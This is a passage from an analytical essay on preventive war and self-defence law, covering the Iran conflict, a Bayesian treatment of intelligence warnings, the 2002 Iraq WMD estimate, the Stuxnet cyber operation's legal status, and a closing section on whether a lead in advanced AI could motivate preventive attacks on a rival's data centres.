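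This reply is somewhat persuasive against a rule that would require a new justification for force after every quiet week. An enemy could exploit such a rule by attacking, stopping, and attacking again whenever it was ready. But Rubinstein also denies that necessity and proportionality apply throughout a conflict, and Watkin expects most support for the view that they do. Watkin also asks what had changed since Trump declared the nuclear threat obliterated, and regards the shifting American explanations as the weakest part of the case. Corn and Kittrie's rule could allow self-defence to continue for as long as the hostile government exists, because it lets self-defence last until the enemy has lost either the will or the capacity to attack.

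Dunlap's fallback argument is that Iran did pose an imminent threat. He cites Rubio, who said that in a year or 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that it would cross a "line of immunity". If Rubio was right, the United States still had at least a year left to act, which is a reason to continue the Oman-mediated talks rather than bomb in February.

### How the argument avoids the test of imminence

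Governments that broaden the meaning of imminence still have to argue that an attack is coming, even if they are vague about when. A government that claims to be in an ongoing conflict only has to show that an earlier conflict never ended. Suppose B shelled one of A's border posts two years ago, A fired back, and the two agreed to a ceasefire. If the ceasefire did not end the conflict, A can bomb B's weapons factory tomorrow without evidence that B plans to attack. A does not have to call the raid preemptive or preventive, because a weapons factory is an ordinary target in a war.

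That makes sense in a continuous war, but it works badly for rivals that fight briefly and then stop. Under the test Rubinstein uses, a conflict ends only when renewed fighting has become unlikely, which is rarely true of old enemies. He also counts both sides' military planning as evidence that the war continued, so A's own preparations to bomb the factory would help to justify bombing it. B could use the same argument to justify attacking A's airfields, since each side will say that the other started the conflict.

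The argument also depends on who began the fighting, because Egan's rule covers only a state that has *lawfully* resorted to force. Rubinstein dates the start of the conflict to June 2025 at the latest, and Israel began those hostilities by attacking Iran. If that attack was lawful only because an Iranian attack was imminent, he still has to show that imminence. If he relies instead on the missile attacks of 2024, he has to answer Finucane's point that they followed Israeli strikes on Iranian officials and allies, and explain why the missile attacks still required a response in 2026.

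Israel could have made a similar argument about Osirak, because Iraq had sent troops to fight Israel in 1948 and had never signed an armistice. The cases differ because Iran and Israel had exchanged fire much more recently. But in 1981 the United States still asked whether Iraq was planning an attack, despite the unfinished war.

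## How sure a state must be before it strikes

A government that claims to be forestalling an attack has to show how good its evidence of that attack is, while one that says it is continuing an old war does not. The evidence gets harder to find the further off the attack is. Fuelled bombers and radio traffic can mislead A, but they are evidence about something that is happening now. B's ministers may not have thought yet about what to do with the factory in three years, when they may be out of office, so there may be no decision for A's spies to discover.

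### What a warning is worth

Suppose A's intelligence service watches 1,000 suspected weapons programmes, of which 50, or 5 per cent, are real threats. Its analysts flag 90 per cent of the real threats and 10 per cent of the harmless programmes. They therefore flag 45 real threats and 95 harmless programmes, so only about 32 per cent of the 140 flagged programmes are real threats. A minister who hears that the service is "90 per cent accurate" may assume that a flagged programme is almost certainly dangerous, when it is probably harmless.

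Visible preparations for an attack, such as an order for bombers to take off at dawn, are better evidence because few peaceful states make them. If only 0.5 per cent of the harmless cases set off a warning, A would get about 5 false alarms alongside its 45 correct warnings, and a warning would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Building a chemical plant or buying uranium is weaker evidence because peaceful states do those things too.

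A second warning helps if it is independent of the first. If another service with the same error rates examines the 140 flagged programmes, it will flag about 40 of the real threats and 10 of the harmless programmes, so a programme that both services flag has about an 81 per cent chance of being a real threat. If both services rely on the same informant, however, the chance stays at 32 per cent.

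In practice nobody knows the 5 per cent figure. Governments remember threats that became wars much better than those that didn't, so they are likely to guess too high.

### How a large harm lowers the threshold

A also has to decide how likely a threat must be before it strikes. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm A fears, *e* the chance that a strike would avert it, and *C* the cost of striking, in the same units as *H*. On average a strike averts *p* × *e* × *H* of harm, so it pays only if:

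*p* > *C*/(*eH*)

Suppose *C* is 20 and *e* is 0.5. The table applies the formula to the programmes that A's analysts have been watching.

| Feared harm (*H*) | Probability needed | What A could strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 per cent | Nothing on a single warning, since a flagged programme is a real threat only 32 per cent of the time |
| 1,000 | 4 per cent | Every flagged programme, or every suspected one if A has no intelligence at all |
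| 10,000 | 0.4 per cent | Every suspected programme, even those the analysts did not flag, of which about 0.6 per cent are real threats |

The table quantifies Vattel's trade-off between likelihood and magnitude. In the last row, intelligence cannot affect the decision, because no analyst's report could bring the probability below the threshold.

There is a reasonable case for accepting this result. People evacuate a building for a small chance of a bomb, and few people think they should wait until a bomb is more likely than not. If *H* is 1,000 and *p* is 10 per cent, A's expected loss is 100 if it does nothing and 70 if it strikes, with 20 from the strike itself and 50 from the harm that may still follow. A government that refused to strike because the threat was only 10 per cent likely would choose the larger expected loss for its own people.

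But people who evacuate a building mostly inconvenience themselves, whereas most of those who die in A's strike will be B's people. At 10 per cent, nine strikes in ten would hit a country that posed no such threat. A can count B's dead in *C*, and should, but the formula still justifies killing them if the feared harm is large enough. It also depends most on the least reliable numbers. Analysts who can tell a likely threat from an unlikely one may be unable to tell a 4 per cent threat from a 0.4 per cent one, and ministers can always imagine a worse *H*.

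The formula also assumes that *C* stays the same as the stakes rise, which is often wrong because a strike may provoke the war A fears. Suppose a strike has a probability *f* of causing the harm *H*. The threshold then becomes *C*/(*eH*) + *f*/*e*. If *f* is 10 per cent and *e* is 0.5, the threshold never falls below 20 per cent, however large *H* becomes. A government that admits its own attack could cause the catastrophe can therefore take the danger seriously and still need good evidence before it strikes.

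Huntsman (2018) recounts in *Just Strike* that Vice President Dick Cheney held that even a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani help with an al-Qaeda weapon of mass destruction called for the same American response as a certainty. Cheney was not using even the simpler formula. Weighing a small probability against a large harm is defensible, but treating 1 per cent as 100 per cent removes the probability from the decision. It would justify a strike at 1 per cent even where the formula required 4 per cent.

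### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, as Washington debated a war with Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment by U.S. intelligence agencies. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a later Senate inquiry. They finished this one within weeks. *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2002) contains its key judgements.

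American, British and Australian specialists in the Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion of March 2003. The table compares the estimate with their findings, as the WMD Commission's *Case Study* reports them.

| Subject | What most agencies judged in 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 |
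| Aluminium tubes | Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium | Iraq most probably wanted them for 81-mm rockets |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tons | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of new production |
| Biological weapons | Iraq had an active programme and mobile factories | No stocks and no mobile factories |
| Missiles | Iraq had exceeded the UN's range limit | The agencies were right |

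Some agencies had disagreed at the time. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but found no "compelling case" that he was pursuing an integrated programme to get them, and declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon. It thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, because of the quantity, how Iraq had tested them and how little it had done to hide the purchase. It also called the claim that Iraq sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Department of Energy's experts agreed that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, though the department still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents.

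The dissenters were right about the tubes, but none of them challenged the main judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A president who had listened only to them would still have believed that Iraq had those weapons.

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed these weapons, moderate confidence about the nuclear timetable, and low confidence about when Saddam would use any of them, the question that mattered most to a claim of self-defence. They thought Iraq was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the moment, for fear of giving Washington a stronger cause for war, but would probably attempt them if Saddam believed that an invasion threatening his regime was imminent or unavoidable. In the formula's terms, the agencies were warning that *f* was well above zero.

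According to the Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam wanted to recreate the weapons capability that Iraq had essentially lost in 1991, but only after the UN lifted its sanctions. He had no written plan, and his lieutenants knew the aim from years of working with him and from his occasional remarks. The investigators also thought that by 2000 or 2001 he had undermined much of the international support for sanctions. These findings help the war's defenders argue that Iraq might have become dangerous later, but they are also evidence that sanctions had worked for a decade. Maintaining sanctions would have cost far less than an invasion. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the group, could not rule out a few leftover weapons but called this unlikely.

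### What went wrong

The British and American inquiries blamed weak sources and poor reasoning more than dishonesty. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, criticised the government for relying too heavily on questionable human sources (Arms Control Association, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). By then the intelligence service had withdrawn some of those sources' reports, including claims that Iraq had recently made biological agents, because the sources had proved unreliable (Acronym Institute).

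Butler also criticised the dossier that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002. He concluded that its language might have left readers thinking there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was, and that its compilers should not have included the claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes, according to RFE/RL (2004). He found no deliberate distortion, but readers who don't see the caveats will misjudge the probability even when no one intends to deceive them.

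The US WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, reported in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence on mobile biological factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. People inside the agencies knew of doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. The commission also found that the president's daily briefing made thin evidence look strong, because repeated reports on a subject seemed to confirm one another even when they came from the same source.

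The analysts' reasoning was worse than their sources. The WMD Commission accepted that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors. But the suspicion became a presumption, and analysts "shifted the burden of proof" by looking for evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Analysts who treat both a confession and a denial as signs of guilt cannot learn from either. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes exactly matched the size and material of rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996.

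The analysts were suspicious because the agencies had underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a much larger programme than they had imagined. That mistake made them readier to see a threat. Greater suspicion leads to fewer missed threats but more false alarms, so a government needs better evidence to reduce both.

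The commissioners found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. However, they had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so this finding does not clear the Bush administration of exaggerating it.

### How uncertainty can cause a war

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that hidden arming can lead to wars like the one in Iraq even when both governments reason well. Fearon and Powell showed how a foreseeable shift in power can cause war. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If state A can see everything state B builds, B will not build a weapons factory, because A would attack before the factory shifted the balance of power, and so there is no war. If A cannot see what B builds, B may be tempted to arm in secret. A knows this and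 may attack without conclusive evidence.

Suppose A has no useful intelligence. If B always armed, A would always strike, so B would do better not to arm. If B never armed, A would never strike, so B would do better to arm. In the only stable outcome, neither side is predictable. B arms with probability *C*/(*eH*), the threshold at which A does equally well by striking or waiting. With the original figures, B arms 40 per cent of the time, so 60 per cent of A's strikes hit a B that has not armed. A more effective threat discourages arming but also makes a larger share of strikes mistaken. If A gets better bombs and *e* rises to 0.8, B arms only 25 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of A's strikes hit a B that has not armed.

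B could escape this by letting A inspect the factory. Saddam had reasons not to allow full inspections, even though proving that he was harmless would have reassured Washington. The Survey Group found that he wanted to satisfy the inspectors enough to end sanctions while preserving Iraq's weapons expertise and without losing face. It also found that he needed to look strong to deter his enemies, above all Iran.

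Uncertainty does not always make war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticizes the standard models for assuming that states know how power will shift. When states must estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, the commitment problem can still cause war, but less often than those models predict. The two arguments concern different kinds of ignorance. A may hesitate if it does not know how much the factory will help B, but attack if it suspects that B is hiding a factory.

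### Who must prove what

Before the 2003 invasion, American and British leaders often argued as if Iraq had to prove that it was disarmed. They had some basis for this, since the Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm and account for its weapons. But that duty is different from a rule that any state may attack if Iraq's answers are unsatisfactory. In the law of self-defence, the state that used force has to prove its case.

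The International Court of Justice applied that rule in the Oil Platforms case in November 2003. During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and a mine badly damaged an American warship, the Samuel B. Roberts. The United States blamed Iran both times, attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf and claimed self-defence. The judges held that the United States had to prove Iran's responsibility and had failed to do so. They found its satellite images of the supposed missile site unclear. They also gave little weight to a threat that Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, had made three months before the missile attack. The navy had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but the judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

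The United States lost this argument even though the attacks had already happened and there was a damaged tanker and warship to examine. A state that strikes first has to prove its claims about a future attack. If the judges demanded equally strong evidence, A could probably defend the midnight raid only with something as direct as the intercepted order, and could not defend the raid on the factory at all.

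Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the Court for not saying how strong the proof had to be. Mary Ellen O'Connell and James Green have each proposed that states claiming self-defence should have "clear and convincing" evidence. In American law this means more than a bare probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A fixed standard has a great advantage over the threshold formula, because A cannot lower it by imagining a more terrible harm. But A might have to accept a real risk of catastrophe because its evidence, though good, falls short of the standard.

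Even a high standard can be misleading if a government applies it to each part of its case separately. Suppose state A is 80 per cent sure that state B has a weapons programme, 80 per cent sure that B would use the weapons if it had them, and 80 per cent sure that this is the last chance to stop it. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all three are right is only about 51 per cent. A should have to meet the standard for all three judgements together.

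Governments often say, sometimes correctly, that they cannot publish their best evidence without exposing an agent or revealing what their satellites can detect. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the Court accepted that a state may have to rely on inference when the evidence lies inside another state's territory, but it required the inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Secrecy also hides mistakes. A week before Congress voted on Iraq, the CIA released a public version of the October estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between this version and the classified text. The public version omitted the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme, although publishing that dissent need not have exposed any source.

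Confidential review of a state's evidence is better than either full publication or blind trust. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency's staff quickly found an error that American intelligence had missed, and on 7 March its head told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The United States still invaded Iraq later that month, so such a review protects people only if governments are willing to wait for it and act on the result.

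### Dipert's argument that the problem is knowledge

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, the philosopher Randall Dipert (2006) argues that most objections to preventive war are really objections to acting on bad evidence. He imagines a nation that knows, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that another will attack it in two years. The first nation has no other way to prevent the attack and will lose far more lives if it waits. Dipert thinks it may strike now and is probably obliged to. He considers imminence a wise rule of thumb, because people usually learn more as an event approaches, but thinks it has no moral importance of its own.

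He makes the justification for war roughly proportional to the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do and by the danger of waiting. He also requires each of these three factors to pass a minimum, which avoids the worst result of the threshold formula. A state may not attack on evidence that a threat is only "somewhat likely", however terrible the weapon. Its sources' past record must also give it good reason to trust them.

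To find the minimum, Dipert ran computer simulations in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between attack and peace. Preventive strategies often did better than simple retaliation, and some reduced the total destruction. But once mistaken attacks rose much above 10 per cent, both sides suffered more destruction. He concludes that a state should be correct about 90 per cent of the time, but admits that this figure is sensitive to his inputs. A single warning from A's intelligence service, which is right 32 per cent of the time, falls far short of this standard.

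Dipert also argues that if a government cannot persuade friendly states that have their own intelligence services, this is strong evidence that it does not know enough. The advice is good, but he applies it leniently to Iraq. He thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably sufficient, despite the opposition of France, Germany and others. Allies who share reports and assumptions do not provide independent confirmation, and other major services had also wrongly concluded that Iraq had the weapons. Dipert judged that it was rational to believe Iraq had chemical weapons, but that the evidence on nuclear and biological weapons almost certainly fell short.

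A more basic problem with his simulations is that the preventive players could respond to what their opponent was going to do one or two moves later, which gave them, with some errors, foreknowledge that real governments lack. Dipert is right that a government may now learn more about a coming attack from satellites and intercepted messages than a king once learned from a hand-carried letter about an attack that had already happened. But A cannot learn from these sources what a later government of B will choose, even if they show what B has built and what its ministers have said. A's own behaviour in the meantime may also affect that choice.

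Even perfect knowledge would not answer every objection. Dipert does not think the targets of war have to deserve it, because he treats war as a response to a threat rather than a punishment. But McMahan's question about liability would remain, because better intelligence about B's plans might only confirm that the factory's builders and guards had done nothing to lose their protection.

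## Stuxnet and the legal threshold for force

A might be able to delay B's factory without harming its builders or guards. In 2009 and 2010, a malicious computer worm now known as Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in roughly this way. It broke centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and there are no reports that it injured anyone.

Journalists and most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Neither government has formally accepted responsibility, and Roscini (2014) calls the evidence "at best circumstantial" in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*. According to press reports he cites, the operation began in 2006 under President Bush, with Israeli cooperation, and President Obama expanded it. The worm reached more than 100,000 computers in 155 countries, but Foltz (2012) knew of no physical damage outside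 Iran when he wrote *Stuxnet, Schmitt Analysis, and the Cyber “Use-of-Force” Debate*.

### How much Stuxnet achieved

The usual estimate of the damage comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which used international inspectors' reports to work out that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, from a peak of 8,692. As many as 10 per cent of these unreliable machines might fail in a normal year, so Iran lost in a few months roughly what it might have expected to lose in a year. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could explain the losses but did not rule out bad manufacturing. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of Iran's atomic agency said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

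Estimates of the delay vary far more. The security company Kaspersky Lab thought Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more (Infosecurity Magazine, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*). Foltz reports estimates of several years, which he attributes to the sanctions that kept Iran from buying new centrifuges legally. By February 2011 Albright's team had concluded that the worm helped slow the programme but did not stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium (Dawn, *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on-report*, 2011). Jones's *What Cyber Attack?* (2011) found that Iran's output had stayed steady. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, believes Stuxnet produced at best "a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment.

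*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) is the most sceptical account. Barzashka finds no setback in the inspectors' data and thinks Stuxnet may even have helped Iran, which learned to protect its sites better while the rest of the world believed its programme was in trouble.

Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet, as Barzashka accepts, so this growth does not prove that Stuxnet failed. But output rose even while the centrifuges were breaking. That makes a five-year delay very hard to believe, and a delay of some months fits the evidence better.

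Even a short delay may be worthwhile if the cost is low. Under the threshold formula, *p* > *C*/(*eH*), sabotage with a tenth of an air raid's cost and a tenth of its chance of success requires the same probability that the threat is real. If the cost is a twentieth and the chance of success is still a tenth, half that probability is enough. A government may therefore be tempted to sabotage a programme on evidence that would not persuade it to bomb it.

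### A preventive motive without a preventive war

*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) draws on journalists' investigations to explain why the Bush administration wanted a cyber operation against Iran. Israel was pressing for an attack on Natanz. After the invasion of Iraq, American leaders thought using conventional force again was politically untenable, but they feared that diplomacy would not reassure Israel and might give Iran time to expand its programme. Bush reportedly told his staff he needed a third option, and the military's Strategic Command offered him a cyber operation.

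The motive for Stuxnet was preventive, since the aim was to slow Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon and no Iranian attack was imminent. The United States also wanted to keep an ally from starting a war, so the sabotage was partly a substitute for a preventive strike by that ally. On Levy's narrow definition, such covert action is an alternative to preventive war rather than an example of it.

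Lindsay argues from Stuxnet's complexity that cyber weapons slightly favour strong states, contrary to a common fear that they would let weak states cripple strong ones. If he is right, sabotage is most available to a state like A, which is still stronger than B but expects B to overtake it.

### From a breach of sovereignty to an armed attack

Lawyers classify an operation like Stuxnet mainly by its effects. They distinguish four levels of wrongdoing, which determine what the victim may do in response. The table applies these levels to B's factory, using the majority view of each level.

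| Level | What it involves | Example | What B may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Interfering on another state's territory without its consent | A's software deletes files at the factory | Protest, demand compensation or take countermeasures without force |
| Prohibited intervention | Coercing a state over something it is entitled to decide for itself | A locks the factory's computers until B agrees to abandon it | The same |
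| Use of force | Causing effects comparable to those of physical force | A's software breaks some of the factory's machines | The same |
| Armed attack | Using force of a particularly grave kind | A's software blows up the factory and kills the night shift | Use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |

Spying is hard to place on this scale. International law does not forbid it as such, though Roscini notes that it can breach sovereignty if a foreign agent enters the country without permission. Sabotage is more serious, and he regards an attack like Stuxnet as at least a violation of sovereignty.

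The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen take a more permissive view in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and think a carefully designed operation could stay below every legal threshold. They don't treat a breach of sovereignty as a separate obstacle. If they are right, A may delete the factory's files without breaking international law, provided this does not amount to intervention.

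Intervention requires coercion, and secret sabotage may not coerce anyone. If B believes its computers have simply failed, it does not know that A wants it to do anything. Corn and Jensen say an operation may be coercive if the attacker intends either to dictate the other state's actions or to deprive it of a protected prerogative. Secret sabotage fits the second description better, because B loses the ability to carry out its decision even if it never learns why.

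The coercion must also concern a matter that international law leaves to the state. Iran had agreed not to make nuclear weapons when it ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, so whether to build a bomb was no longer for Iran alone to decide. But Iran said it was enriching uranium for civilian purposes, which the treaty does not ban. Whether Stuxnet was a prohibited intervention therefore depends partly on what the centrifuges were for, which spies and inspectors were trying to determine.

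### How the Tallinn experts classified Stuxnet

Foltz explains that the drafters of the UN Charter chose to ban an instrument, force, rather than a level of harm. They thought it would be easier to agree on whether a state had used force than on how much damage it had done. Economic and political pressure therefore fell outside the ban, however much harm it did. If state A persuades state B's suppliers to stop selling B machinery, B may never finish its factory, but A has not used force. Software does not fit this scheme well, because it can cause as little physical harm as a trade embargo or as much as a bomb.

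In 2009 a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia brought together experts to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Their *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, describes its approach in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium*.

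The experts took the phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case, but the judges had used it to decide which uses of force are grave enough to be armed attacks. The same judgment shows that a use of force need not be an armed attack. The Court held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, even though supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack.

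Comparing effects is easy when software breaks a machine that a bomb or a hammer could also have broken. It is much harder when the software only stops the machine from working. For such cases the experts adopted a list of factors that Schmitt had proposed in 1999 to help predict how governments would classify an operation. Foltz applied Schmitt's original factors to Stuxnet, including these four:

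| Factor | What it measures | Foltz's assessment of Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much physical harm the operation does | Suggests force, because Stuxnet broke equipment in a programme that mattered greatly to Iran, though the damage was fairly minor |
| Immediacy | How quickly the harm appears | Probably suggests something less than force, because the damage took weeks or months |
| Directness | How closely the operation is connected to the harm | Suggests force |
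| Invasiveness | How far the operation intrudes on the state's territory or sovereignty | Suggests force, because Stuxnet entered sensitive and highly secure systems |

Immediacy here means how quickly a cyber operation causes harm, not the imminence of an attack that a state fears. Other factors include how measurable the effects are, how closely a state was involved, and whether the operation was military in character. Stuxnet's effects are hard to measure because researchers still disagree about how many of the centrifuges Iran replaced were broken by the worm, though they can count the replacements.

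The Dutch government endorses the factors but says they are not binding legal criteria. Like Bethlehem's factors, they have no fixed weights, so two governments could reach different answers. This mattered little for Stuxnet because, according to SecurityWeek, the Tallinn experts agreed that any cyber operation that injures people or damages objects is a use of force.

Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force but disagreed over whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack. Both views are defensible. If saboteurs had destroyed 1,000 centrifuges with explosives, any government would have been alarmed, and the plant was one of the most important in Iran. But nobody died, and Natanz went on enriching uranium. Under Gill and Ducheine's low threshold, a cyber operation that does physical damage "of any significance"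 is definitely an armed attack, so Stuxnet probably was one.

Iran could lawfully have used force in reply only if Stuxnet was an armed attack. Even then, Iran would have had to show that force was still necessary, which would have been difficult once the worm had done its damage and Iran had removed it. A counter-attack months later could easily have been retaliation, which the law does not allow.

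The United States does not accept that an armed attack must be graver than other uses of force, and holds that every unlawful use of force gives the victim a right of self-defence. Schmitt calls this position unique and finds it harder to support. It allows a state to respond with force to a series of small attacks, but it also makes it easier for a minor incident to become a lawful reason for war. If Washington helped to launch Stuxnet, and the Tallinn experts were right to call it a use of force, then on the American view Iran had a right to defend itself against the United States.

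States are less sure about cyber operations that cause no physical damage. Norway says sabotage of a power grid or a banking system may be a use of force even without such damage, and France thinks a cyber operation could be an armed attack if it does enough economic damage. The Dutch government wrote in 2019 that there was no international consensus on whether an operation without deaths or physical damage could be an armed attack. Most governments have not said where they would set the threshold for a use of force or for an armed attack.

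### When sabotage needs a claim of self-defence

According to Corn and Jensen, no state, including Iran, has formally called Stuxnet a use of force. The Iranian broadcaster Press TV reported the experts' finding under the headline *US, Israel cyber attacks on Iran act of force* (2013), but a news report is not a legal claim by the government. A formal accusation would have been uncomfortable for Iran, because its officials had played down the damage and might then have had to explain why they were not responding. Iran would also have had to prove who was responsible, which the United States had failed to do in the Oil Platforms case. As with the Syrian reactor, official silence does not mean that governments thought the operation was lawful.

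The classification determines whether the test of imminence applies. Suppose A can delay B's factory by a year either by corrupting the engineers' design files, so that they have to redo their calculations, or by making the machines tear themselves apart. The balance of power changes by the same amount in both cases.

If state A corrupts state B's files, it has probably not used force, so it does not need to claim self-defence or show that an attack by B was imminent. Corn and Jensen make this point about sabotage of the data a rival uses to develop AI. A may still have violated B's sovereignty or intervened in its affairs, but neither wrong depends on how soon B might attack.

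If A breaks the machines, it has used force without B's consent or the Security Council's authorisation, and it cannot claim self-defence because B has attacked nobody and is not about to. The operation therefore has no accepted legal basis, even though it killed nobody and did less harm than an air raid. Stuxnet was in the same position, because the Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran but had not authorised force. Roscini concludes that neither cyber operations nor attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons justify more lenient rules.

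Two operations with the same purpose and strategic result can have very different legal standing because the Charter's ban on force is there to prevent violence, not to guarantee that a state's plans to become stronger will succeed. Sanctions can also delay a factory by a year without being a use of force. But the rule gives governments an incentive to design sabotage that causes delay without visible damage. A government could also try many small operations, each too minor to cross a threshold. Schmitt lists whether states may add up the effects of several operations as an unsettled question.

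### Why countermeasures do not fill the gap

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may commit to make another state comply with obligations it has breached. If state B breaks a trade agreement with state A, for example, A may suspend its own duties to B until B complies. A government seeking a legal basis for sabotage might hope to use this rule because it does not require an armed attack.

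A countermeasure does require a prior wrong, though, and Grotius insisted that a state does not wrong its neighbours by growing stronger. Unless B has broken a disarmament treaty or some other obligation to A, the factory gives A no grounds for a countermeasure. A cannot justify one by predicting that B will break the law in three years.

The countermeasures argument is stronger against Iran, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it obligations that it could breach. Roscini examines whether a state could defend a cyber operation as a response to such a breach. The saboteurs would first have had to show that Iran had broken the treaty, not merely that they suspected it. Even then, the defence would fail if the Tallinn experts were right to classify Stuxnet as a use of force, because countermeasures may not, as a general rule, involve force.

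Secrecy is another difficulty. A state should normally ask the wrongdoer to comply before taking countermeasures, and should stop them once the wrongdoer complies. According to Aanonsen, the managers at Natanz believed human error was breaking their centrifuges. They could hardly have changed Iran's policy to end pressure they did not know about.

### Whether secrecy restrains escalation

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, whose work Aanonsen discusses, argue that cyber operations can sometimes relieve the pressure on a government to use conventional force. Stuxnet seems to be an example, since it gave the Bush administration something to offer Israel instead of an air raid. Secrecy also makes it easier for the target not to retaliate. A government has to respond when the public sees one of its factories burning, but it can call some broken centrifuges minor damage, as Iran did.

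Lindsay's work suggests that fear of retaliation may explain the lack of a war after Stuxnet better than the choice of weapon does. He finds that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is working and each side already has reason to avoid an open fight. The restraint was also incomplete. Several scholars argue that Stuxnet led Iran to build up its own offensive cyber forces and helped start an arms race. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in 2025, so the sabotage at best postponed an air raid.

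Covert operations can also frighten the target into striking first. Suppose B finds A's software in its own air-defence computers. The software may be there to spy, to cause a nuisance or to blind B's radar before an attack. Roscini reports that a cyber attack disabled Syrian radar and anti-aircraft batteries before Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007. If B knows of that case, it may conclude that A's bombers are on their way.

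The other view is that secrecy mainly protects the attacker from judgement. Israel publicly defended the Osirak raid, so other governments could examine its claim and reject it. No government made a claim of self-defence for Stuxnet, so courts had none to investigate, and nobody had to explain why the attack was necessary, show that the evidence about Iran's intentions was good enough, or say what else the attackers had tried.

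Stuxnet became public in 2010, and newspapers soon named the likely attackers, yet Iran did not go to war. This suggests that official silence did more than secrecy to prevent one. The attackers admitted nothing and Iran made no formal accusation, so neither side had to act on what was widely believed to have happened. For the same reason, no court or council has ruled on whether the operation was lawful.

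## Whether a lead in AI gives rivals a motive to attack

The presumed attackers at Natanz knew what they were trying to prevent, because the world has had nuclear weapons since 1945. Nobody has comparable experience of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Some strategists expect the first state with such a system to gain an overwhelming lead. If they are right, B could overtake A by opening a data centre instead of a weapons factory, perhaps within months. In Powell's model, shifts that large and fast are the most dangerous.

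### What would make leaders want to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether this fear could lead to war. RAND, an American research organisation, published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes the study's four variables in *Import AI 430*, and the table applies them to a rival's AI project.

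| Variable | What would strengthen the motive to attack |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | The rival's lead would be large, arrive quickly and last |
| How well an attack would work | The rival depends on a few vulnerable data centres |
| What an attack would cost | The attacker expects little retaliation |
| Whether conflict looks inevitable | The attacker expects a war later, or excessive demands from a stronger rival |

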